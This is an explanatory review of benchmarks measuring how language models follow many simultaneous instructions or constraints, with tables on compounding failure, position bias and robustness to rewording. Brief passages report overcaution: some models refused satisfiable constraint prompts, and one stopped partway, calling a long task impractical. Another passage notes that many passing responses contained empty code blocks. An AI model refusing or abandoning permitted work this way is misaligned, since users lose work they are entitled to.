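| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 85 | 77 | 44 | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 89 | 73 | 56 | 57 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 94 | 77 | 73 | 72 | 48 |

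The first prediction is too high for every model, usually by a wide margin, while the second is within five points. Harada and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave each type of constraint its own success rate. Predictions based on rates from single-constraint prompts were off by an average of 21 points at five constraints and 34 at ten. Using rates from prompts of the same length cut the errors to 4 and 2 points.

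Success therefore falls through compounding, the multiplication in the product model, and through load, the drop in *p* as the list grows. If Gemma 2 2B's per-constraint success rate had stayed at 80%, compounding alone would have reduced its pass rate on five-constraint prompts to about 33%. Load cut the per-constraint rate to 65%, which lowers the predicted pass rate to 12%.

The smaller Gemma 2 model started with a lower *p* than the 9B model, and its constraint-level rate fell more between one and ten constraints, by 25 points compared with 17. But size doesn't explain all the results. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell as much as Llama 3.1 8B's, even though Qwen's IFEval score was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

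Reasoning effort also made a large difference. OpenAI's o3-mini, whose size is undisclosed, met all ten constraints on 53% of prompts at low effort and 78% at high effort.

Harada and colleagues ran a similar test on code, with up to six style rules for short Python programs. With five rules, the 2B Gemma model succeeded 21% of the time and the 9B model 0%. The open models almost never followed the indentation rule, and a model that can't follow one rule fails every prompt that contains it. Large models also had trouble with particular rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others.

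### Up to twelve constraints

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) extended the range to twelve constraints. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, tests 15 models on 36 types of constraint that programs can check. Many are harder than IFEval's, such as making each sentence longer than the last or correctly stating the response's own word count. A program rejects combinations that no response could satisfy.

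Averaged over the models, the constraint-level pass rate for prompts with *k* constraints closely follows this formula:

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous value, so it falls from 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by an average of 0.2 points. The prompt-level rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and less than 2% with eleven.

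The table shows constraint-level rates at four list lengths, the prompt-level rate over all prompts, and the smallest number of constraints at which the model failed more than half its prompts.

| Model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Prompt-level, all prompts | Falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 64.2 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 49.6 | 6 |
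| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 39.4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 36.3 | 11.6 | 2 |

The two Llama models offer the best comparison by size, though neither is small. The 405B model has nearly six times as many parameters as the 70B but passed only 12.4% of prompts, against 11.6% for the 70B. Its lead on individual constraints shrank from 6.2 points with one constraint to 1.0 with twelve, so its success fell slightly more than the smaller model's.

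Some of the other scores reflect how the test extracts answers. The prompts include an instruction to put the answer between tags. If the tags are missing, the program scores the whole response, including any reasoning before the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. The Llama models always used them.

The limit on response length mattered too. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. About half the failures of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable prompts were refusals. Low scores for these models are therefore weak evidence that they can't handle many constraints.

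### Are failures independent?

Vasileva argues that success falls because nearly independent failures accumulate, not because constraints interfere with one another. As evidence, Vasileva reports an average correlation of 0.067 between failures across pairs of constraint types, where 0 would mean the failures were unrelated and 1 would mean the two types always failed together.

The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, one constraint requires an exact number of sentences and another requires the sentences' first letters to spell a word, so a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

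But the overall averages don't fit independence. With eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7% of individual constraints. If failures were independent and every model had this rate, less than 0.1% of prompts (0.407⁸) would satisfy all eight constraints. The actual figure was 5.7%.

Averaging over unequal models explains part of the gap. Suppose one model satisfies 80% of constraints and another 10%. Their average is 45%, which gives a predicted pass rate of about 0.2% on prompts with eight constraints (0.45⁸). But the first model would pass 17% of its prompts (0.8⁸) and the second almost none, so the two would average 8%. Calculating a separate pass rate for each of the 15 real models and then averaging raises the prediction from under 0.1% to 1.5%.

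Differences in difficulty between constraints can also contribute, but only if the easy ones tend to occur together. If half of all constraint types always succeed and the other half always fail, a prompt with eight constraints drawn at random from a large pool has about a one in 256 chance of passing, as 0.5⁸ predicts. If easy constraints appear only with other easy ones, half of all prompts pass. Vasileva's compatibility check could cause some of this grouping, because it rejects about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of twelve.

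Weak correlations between constraints also add up, since eight constraints form 28 pairs. If a language model satisfies 43% of constraints and the outcomes are independent, it should satisfy all eight constraints on 0.12% of prompts. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, would predict about 0.65%, more than five times as many.

Clustering may also be stronger in some models than the average correlation indicates, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair. For example, missing answer tags can make every constraint in a response fail at once. Even GPT-5.5 passed more prompts than the product model predicts. In prompts with six constraints, it satisfied 85.8% of individual constraints, which gives a predicted pass rate of 40%, but it passed at least half of those prompts.

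Weak correlations wouldn't rule out interference, because failures within lists of the same length could still be independent if each added constraint made all the others a little harder to meet. The fall in the constraint-level rate from 72% to 41% is a sign that constraints do make one another harder to meet, even if no particular pair stands out.

### Which constraints fail first?

As more constraints are added, success falls most for those that a model must track throughout its response. The table gives success rates from Vasileva for constraints that were easy for models when given alone.

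| Constraint | Alone | Average over all list lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Alternating short and long sentences | 87 | 38 |
| First letters of sentences spell a word | 99 | 50 |
| Exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Required words | 98 | 80 |
| No digits | 99 | 83 |
| One forbidden word | 98 | 90 |

As constraints were added, success rates for constraints on overall structure fell about twice as fast, relative to where they started, as those for constraints on particular words or letters. Near misses were common for the constraints whose success rates fell fastest. When the prompt banned repeating any word, responses earned 79% in partial credit, but 28% fully complied.

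One likely reason success falls as constraints are added is that meeting one structural constraint can break another. A model can add a required word almost anywhere, but adding a sentence to reach a required sentence count may push the text over a word limit.

Some prompts were deliberately impossible to satisfy in full, and the results show which constraints models give up. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models included the required words 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a prompt asked for certain numbers but banned digits, models obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the number requirement.

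A response can pass a check without doing what the user wanted. When a prompt asked for a set number of code blocks, 82% of the passing responses contained empty ones.

### Planning, checking and retrying

Vasileva tried three ways to improve results without retraining, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the response made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5's success rate fell below half at seven constraints with a plan and at eight in a comparison run without one. Giving DeepSeek V4 Pro more room to write, without asking for a plan, raised the number of constraints at which its success rate fell below half from three to five.

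Having the model check and revise its own response raised the prompt-level rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. This moved GPT-5.5's threshold by one constraint.

Retrying helped more. Vasileva generated five responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. If a model has a 20% chance on each try and the tries are independent, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time. With independent tries, the largest gains for the three models would have been 51 to 54 points, but they were only 22 to 24. The models tended to fail the same prompts each time, even though nearly every response was worded differently. Retrying also requires a program that can identify the successful response.

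### Constraints spread over a conversation

Xu, Chen and colleagues tested more recent small models in *COMPLEXIF* (November 2026). One half of their benchmark has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints from IFBench. The constraints appear in different messages, and a program checks whether the final response meets all of them.

Across 14 models, the average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The table gives results for some of the models. Thinking mode was off for the Qwen and Gemma models and on for Claude and Gemini.

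| Model | One | Two | Three | All tasks | Share of the one-constraint rate kept at three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.7 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.2 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32.5 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 23.5 | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 27.5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 38% |
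| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 53% |

Larger Qwen3.5 models did better overall, but as constraints were added, the success rate at all three sizes fell to just over a third of its one-constraint level. The 27B model dropped more percentage points than the 4B (19.0 against 12.7) because it started from a higher rate. The small models were worse at these constraints from the start, but they were no worse at combining them.

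The product model, which assumes that a model satisfies each constraint independently, underestimated the success of all 14 models, by an average of 3 percentage points at two constraints and 6 at three. For example, if Qwen3.5-4B satisfied each constraint independently 19.7% of the time, it would pass 0.8% of tasks with three constraints, but it passed 7.0%.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to shared difficulty, meaning that some tasks make all their constraints hard to meet. In a subset of 1,168 tasks, 421 were solved by no model and 46 by every model. If largely the same easy tasks account for most successes at every model size, small and large models will keep similar shares of their successes as constraints are added.

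Task selection may add to this effect. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which removes many of the hardest combinations. This could also explain why adding constraints doesn't seem to lower success in this test. Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 19.7% of constraints when tasks had one and 29.1% when they had three, the opposite of the trend in ManyIFEval.

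The number of messages made no measurable difference, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The type of constraint mattered much more. Models satisfied 53% of format constraints but only 20% of sentence constraints. None of the 12 Claude and open models ever wrote a 26-sentence story whose sentences began with the letters A to Z in order.

Turning thinking on raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 16.0% to 28.0%, and that of the 27B model from 22.3% to 37.6%. The 9B model with thinking beat the 27B model without it. Thinking also raised the number of tokens per response from about 700 to between 5,300 and 6,100.

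How well thinking worked also depended on the sampling settings. When the 9B model always picked the most likely next token, it got stuck in loops on 73% of tasks and never answered. With the random sampling Qwen recommends, only 2% of its responses were cut off by the length limit.

### Scores that give partial credit

LIFT-Bench, the document-drafting test that accompanies LIFT's training prompts, shows much larger differences between models. Goldstein and colleagues compared documents with few constraints per section to documents with up to eight. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for short documents. The "whole document" column covers tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the entire text.

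| Model | Few constraints per section | Most constraints per section | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 nano's score fell by a third as constraints were added, while GPT-5.5's fell by 4%. The score gives credit for each constraint that a response satisfies, so compounding can't explain the drop. The added load makes individual constraints harder to satisfy, even when the new constraints apply to other parts of the document. Goldstein and colleagues looked at sections with a fixed number of constraints while the rest of the document gained more. For each step up in density, section scores fell by 5.5% in GPT-5 nano, 4.7% in Qwen3-32B, 1.5% in GPT-5.5 and 0.4% in Kimi K3.

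The type of constraint may be part of the reason. Nano's score fell more steeply with the number of constraints that need a judge, such as covering a particular topic, than with the number that a program can check. The judge accepted 45 of 78 responses that people had rejected, so the scores for these constraints are uncertain.

GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 when constraints applied to the whole document, so it isn't worse in every setting. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, and the two are from different generations.

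*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a set of 4,000 business-writing prompts with up to 20 constraints each. Two models of known size, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 92.2% and 92.7%, and were within six points of each other on each of the 21 constraint types. The test is lenient, though, because it counts a constraint as satisfied if the response scores at least half marks on it.

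With more than 15 constraints, compliance dropped in nearly all the models, most sharply in two 8B reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Both ran compressed to about four bits per weight, so size may not be the only reason for their sharper drop.

Some failures were specific to a single constraint. When told to organise the text into lists with dashes, the DeepSeek model complied 7% of the time, against 97% for Llama 3.1 8B. Constraints could also conflict. Models that had to use certain keywords were less likely to reach the required level of readability.

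### Comparing sizes within families

The next table shows how much of its initial pass rate each model keeps as constraints are added. It includes the other half of ComplexIF, which has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as keeping to a persona. Language models judge most of these requirements, and a response passes only if it meets all of them.

| Test | Constraints | Smaller model | Larger model |
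|---|---|---|---|
| ManyIFEval | 1 → 5 | Gemma 2 2B: 80 → 8 (keeps 10%) | Gemma 2 9B: 91 → 37 (41%) |
| ComplexIF, programs | 1 → 3 | Qwen3.5-4B: 19.7 → 7.0 (36%) | Qwen3.5-27B: 30.2 → 11.2 (37%) |
| ComplexIF, programs | 1 → 3 | Gemma 4 12B: 32.5 → 11.2 (34%) | Gemma 4 31B: 38.6 → 12.1 (31%) |
| ComplexIF, mostly judges | 1–3 → 10–14 | Qwen3.5-4B: 68.5 → 30.8 (45%) | Qwen3.5-27B: 73.6 → 42.4 (58%) |
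| ComplexIF, mostly judges | 1–3 → 10–14 | Gemma 4 12B: 73.3 → 41.5 (57%) | Gemma 4 31B: 78.0 → 38.3 (49%) |

Gemma 2 2B is the clearest case of a small model whose success falls faster, and it is also the smallest and one of the oldest models in the table. Qwen3.5-4B's success fell no faster than the 27B's on the IFBench constraints, but faster on the judged requirements. The difference between ComplexIF and LIFT therefore depends less on size alone than on the kind and number of constraints.

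Each judged requirement is easier to meet on its own. Qwen3.5-4B met 87% of them and the 27B met 91%. Across a dozen requirements, this four-point gap compounds into a clear difference in how often the models meet all of them, as the product model predicts. With only three hard constraints, a gap compounds less, and both models pass mostly on the easier tasks.

Gemma 4 shows the opposite pattern, with the larger model doing worse than the smaller one on the longest lists, but that group has only 236 tasks and the gap is small enough to be chance. For models of about 4B parameters and above, the success rate on individual constraints is a better guide to success on a long list than parameter count.

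## What happens with dozens or hundreds of instructions?

A company's standing instructions to a chatbot can include dozens or hundreds of rules. At that scale, different kinds of rules start to contradict one another, so the longest tests mostly repeat one simple kind of instruction. The best models of 2025 could follow hundreds of these at once, and the best of 2026 can apparently follow thousands. Models still fail on much shorter lists that include other kinds of rules.

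### Up to 500 required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. The researchers took the words from American companies' annual filings, removed near-synonyms and kept the 500 that were hardest for a small model to produce. A program searches each report for the exact words. The researchers reran the prompt if a model refused, wrote a bare list or produced an incoherent report.

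They tested 20 models from seven providers, with five runs at each list length. The table gives the percentage of required words that the reports included, which is a constraint-level pass rate.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | Pattern of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 | Threshold |
| o3 (high effort) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 | Threshold |
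| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 | Linear |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 | Linear |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 | Exponential |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 | Exponential |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 | Exponential |

In the threshold pattern, a model includes nearly every word up to some point, at 150 words or more, and then declines faster. In the linear pattern, it declines steadily. In the exponential pattern, it drops steeply at first and then levels off at 7% to 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at 500 words, 68% according to the paper's summary.

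The exponential pattern is easier to understand as a count of the words included. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 of 50 words, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500. The count hardly changed, so the percentage fell as the list grew, and it would presumably keep falling on a longer list. One likely reason is that Haiku's reports didn't get longer. It took about 10 seconds per response at both ends of the range, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time rose from 17 seconds to 72.

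Reasoning helped some models, but the benefit was limited. At medium effort, OpenAI's o4-mini included about 217 of 250 required words but only 172 of 500. Its response time fell from 436 seconds to 29, so it probably reasoned much less about the longer list. Grok 3 scored 61.9% on the 500-word list without reasoning, almost as high as o3. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.9% without reasoning and 39.9% with it.

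### Missing words and near misses

IFScale separates modification errors, where the model writes a variant of the required word, such as "strategic" for "strategy", from omission errors, where the word is missing altogether. A variant counts as a modification error only if it shares at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. One of the researchers' examples, "accountable" for "accountability", shares too few, so some variants probably count as omissions.

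When asked to include 500 words, every model omitted far more words than it modified. Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for each modification, and o3 made about six. Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to use a word where weaker models drop it. But GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before responding, had a lower ratio than o3, about five.

The ratio also depends heavily on how many words a model omits. Combining it with the accuracy scores shows that all three sizes of GPT-4.1 used variants for about 7% to 8% of the required words, while omissions rose from about 43% in the largest model to 77% in the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano.

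### The bias towards earlier instructions

To measure the effect of position, the researchers divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means the model missed later words more often. The ratio was low for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words and mostly settled between 1.0 and 1.5 above 300 words. GPT-4.1 mini's ratio was 3.4 at 100 words and 1.6 at 500. The researchers conclude that models follow early instructions more reliably when they start to have difficulty with the length of the list, but make errors almost evenly across it when there are far too many instructions to handle.

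This fading occurs partly because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Claude 3.5 Haiku missed 91.5% of the words in the longest lists, so its ratio of late to early errors could not have been higher than about 1.34, and it was 1.17. If the middle third had the average error rate, Haiku included about 16% of the words in the first third and 1% of those in the last. For 100-word lists, the same calculation gives 59% and 28%. The gap in percentage points was therefore smaller in the longest lists, but the relative advantage of early words was much larger. Putting the most important instructions first may still help when a model has more instructions than it can follow.

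### Larger and smaller models

Within each family, the smaller versions included fewer words:

| Models, largest first | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, mini, nano | 95.4, 80.0, 51.6 | 48.9, 27.2, 16.2 |
| GPT-4o, mini | 49.0, 41.8 | 15.4, 10.4 |
| Grok 3, mini | 98.8, 92.8 | 61.9, 36.4 |

The developers have not published the sizes of these models, but the order is consistent within a family. It does not hold across families. GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 nano at both lengths, although nano is presumably much smaller.

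Among the models with published sizes, larger ones also didn't always do better. Qwen3-235B included 77.6% of 100 required words, while Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400B parameters, included 50.4%. At 500 words, Maverick's typical result was probably close to that of the 109B Scout. Its average of 27.7% was much higher than Scout's, but the standard deviation over its five runs was 40.4 points, and one nearly perfect run and four of about 10% would produce both figures. None of the models with a published size has fewer than ten billion parameters, so IFScale can't show how quickly small models decline.

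### The 2026 rerun

Newer models do far better, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 article by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents. Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were within three points of the originals for short lists and within about ten for 500-word lists. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a 10,000-word vocabulary and extended the lists.

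| Model | Result on longer lists | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 | None described |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of 5,000 words | Refused prompts whose words seemed dangerous in combination |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000 | Beyond that, used its whole output allowance on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% up to 5,000, with one dip at 4,000 | Beyond that, sometimes stopped partway and called the task impractical |

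Arize estimates a roughly tenfold improvement, from 200 or 300 instructions to about 2,000. The rise to perfect scores at 500 words is the best-supported result, because it comes from the original word list. Results above 500 words come from few runs and use a different vocabulary, which may be easier or harder. Arize made 250 calls to GPT-4.1 but only 92 to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek, including trial runs. For Claude, it removed words that a safety filter flagged and retried many refusals. Arize has released its code, but no one seems to have independently confirmed the tenfold figure yet.

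Even at 99%, a report would be missing about 50 of 5,000 required words. The result is also little evidence of how models handle other kinds of constraints, since Vasileva found that GPT-5.5 failed more than half its prompts once they had seven mixed constraints.

### Rule format and placement

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether a better layout helps a model follow a long list of rules. Models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The rules appeared as Markdown (headings and bullet points), plain text, prose or a table, either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, or in the user's message.

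The table gives prompt-level pass rates, in percent, averaged over formats and placements. Thinking mode was off for the two Qwen models.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
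| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Even these low rates can result from few missed rules. Under the product model, Sonnet 5's 23.8% at 40 rules corresponds to following each rule about 96% of the time.

No format was consistently best. Switching between Markdown and plain text usually changed the share of rules followed by no more than about two percentage points, though Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules. The main exception was Gemini, whose share at 40 rules was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text. Many of the affected responses contained a fragment of the model's internal rule-checking instead of an essay.

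The placement of the rules often mattered more than their format, but the direction of the effect varied by model. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's score by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B's by 5.1. It lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and Qwen 27B's by 1.8, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Eliav recommends splitting up a prompt with more than about 40 rules instead of refining its format, but didn't test whether splitting helps.

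### Measuring capacity in rules

Required words differ in difficulty, because some fit a business report better than others. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, proposed a more uniform unit of instruction, a rule that replaces one word with another. The model receives rules such as "lake -> stone" and a text of random one-syllable nouns. It must copy the text, making every replacement and changing nothing else. For example, "cab lake reign lake" should become "cab stone reign stone".

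Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini 2,958 of these tasks, with up to 256 rules and 10,240 words of text. A statistical model separated the effects of text length, position in the text, the number of rules, each rule's place in the list, and density (the share of distinct words that have a rule). It adds these effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success.

The capacity calculation works like a budget:

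1. Under the easiest conditions, GPT-4o mini's log-odds of a correct replacement are 18.8.
2. Allowing for differences between tasks, 95% accuracy needs log-odds of about 5.0. This leaves 13.8 to spend.
3. Each added rule has two costs, one for making the list longer and one for its own place in the list. Later places cost more.
4. The total cost reaches 13.8 at about 37 rules, with a margin of error of about five.

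Kutomanov says explicitly that the capacity isn't the point at which individual replacements become 95% accurate. About 11 of the 13.8 comes from adding up the place penalties of all the rules, although each penalty affects only one rule. In the fitted formula, the 37th rule loses about 0.6 for its place and 2.2 for the length of the list, but its log-odds are still about 16, far above the 95% mark. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many rules a user should write.

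Accuracy was much lower when the rules applied to a larger share of the words. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half the replacements correctly when the text had only eight different words, and nearly all of them when it had 64. The estimated capacity fell to about 18 or 19 rules when every word needed replacing.

Models followed later rules less often here too. The odds of success for the 65th to 128th rules were about a third of those for the first. But this bias isn't universal. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Li's team in which models had to include up to 20 listed words. Llama 2 13B and GPT-4 favoured words early in the list, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B favoured later ones.

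A November follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), changed what the October estimate seems to measure. The first scoring program compared lines by number, so a repeated line could make correct replacements further down count as wrong. Under the new program, which matches lines by content, at most 16% of the earlier failures counted as wrong replacements in the right place. Most of the rest occurred because the model lost its place in the text or the old program couldn't match the lines. When GPT-4o mini kept its place, it made about 95% of the replacements correctly.

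The follow-up estimates capacities of 10 to 36 rules for seven models, including GPT-4o mini, at 50% accuracy instead of 95%. The October estimate for GPT-4o mini at 50% accuracy was 44 to 46 rules.

### Why required words are easier to stack

On IFScale, GPT-4o included 83% of the required words when there were 50. It did about as well in a test by Harada and colleagues with only ten mixed constraints, meeting 85% of them.

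Once a report contains a required word, adding more text can't undo that, but any new sentence can break a constraint on the whole response, such as a word limit.

Constraints on the whole text also make one another harder to meet. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) say two constraints are in soft conflict if a response can meet both, but only with difficulty. For example, it is hard to write at least 300 words without repeating any. They tested constraints in pairs and counted the responses that missed at least one of the two. Each prompt's conflict score is the sum of the counts for its pairs, divided by its number of constraints. The average score rose from 0.24 with two constraints to 2.03 with ten.

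That rise comes almost entirely from each constraint having more others to clash with. Each constraint has one partner in a list of two and nine in a list of ten, but the score per partner is about 0.23 in both, which suggests that the pairs don't become harder. The score also includes failures on constraints that are hard on their own, so it overstates conflict.

Including one required word can also make it harder to include the others. Kutomanov points out that IFScale rejects bare lists, so all the words have to fit into one coherent text. A fixed length can add to the difficulty, since a 150-word essay cannot contain 200 different required words. Eliav's essays had to stay within a set word count, whereas IFScale lets a report grow with the list.

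## Do models still obey constraints when the request is reworded?

Most tests of constraints word each request only one way. When researchers reword the requests, models fail some that they passed before, and the smallest models fail the most. However, models with similar IFEval scores show similar drops, and the larger ones have no consistent advantage. Small models are at a clearer disadvantage when an instruction, such as a request for a wrong answer, contradicts what they normally do.

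### IFEval++ and reliable@k

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A language model wrote three variants of each of these kinds:

- **Rephrasing** changes the wording but keeps the task and the constraints. A request for a blog post "with at least 400 words" becomes a request for a blog-style article that "should be at least 400 words long".
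- **Distractor addition** keeps the original prompt and adds another formatting constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The scoring program checks only the original constraints.
- **Reconfiguration** changes a constraint's value, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. If the constraint has no value to change, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

GPT-5-mini then looked for faulty variants. Its prompt included the scoring program's code, so it could spot requests that didn't match what the program checked. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 variants in which the researchers had planted errors. The researchers also corrected dozens of prompts in IFEval itself, including one that banned commas but required the response to repeat a text containing them.

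The measure, reliable@*k*, credits a model only if it passes all *k* versions of a request. If passed(*y*ⱼ) is 1 when the response to version *j* meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, then for each request:

reliable@*k* = 1 if passed(*y*₁) + passed(*y*₂) + … + passed(*y*ₖ) = *k*, and 0 otherwise

The reported score is the average over all requests. Suppose two models each answer four versions of two requests. One passes all four versions of one request and none of the other, while the second model passes two versions of each. Both pass half of their prompts, but reliable@4 is 50% for the consistent model and zero for the inconsistent one.

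Reliable@10 covers the original prompt and its nine variants, so it can't exceed the score on the originals. Some drop is almost inevitable because each variant gives the model another chance to fail.

### Separating rewording from harder constraints

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, with reasoning enabled where a model supported it. The score fell by 61.8% in relative terms for Qwen3-0.6B and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most reliable model. These drops overstate the effect of rewording because only three of the nine variants are pure rephrasings. Other variants add a distractor, which gives the model more to handle, or reconfigure the constraints. The instructions for reconfiguration asked for constraints that were typically "more challenging" than the originals.

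The table separates the three kinds. Each of the middle columns gives reliable@4, which covers the original prompt and three variants of one kind.

| Model | IFEval | Rephrased | Distractor added | Reconfigured | Reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.5 | 55.1 | 49.4 | 46.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 52.1 |
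| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.4 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.3 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 69.7 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8 | 64.7 | 57.1 | 53.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.3 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
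| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |

Rephrasing alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Qwen3-0.6B's by 16.6. Among the Qwen3 models, the drop shrank with size up to 14B, then grew again at 32B. It was also smaller for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B version, but hardly differed between the two Gemma models.

Failure on a reconfigured prompt can still indicate inconsistency if the new constraint is no harder. In a pilot test, Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 48 requests with word limits rising from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many responses fail, although the new limit is slightly looser.

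Some of the loss from rephrasing may come from inconsistency that occurs even when the wording stays the same. When Qwen3-8B had to pass repeated runs of the same prompt with random sampling, its score fell from 87.6% to 71.0%. That is lower than its score across three rephrasings, where it always chose the most likely token. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell much less over repeated runs, from 92.1% to 85.6%.

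*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) isolates the constraint's wording more strictly, changing only that wording and keeping the task, required count, checking program and decoding settings the same. Models could still meet a constraint in one wording and miss it in another, and their rankings also changed.

### Does reliability follow size or the IFEval score?

Among the 26 open models, reliable@10 correlates more strongly with the original IFEval score (rank correlation of about 0.89) than with total parameter count (about 0.59).

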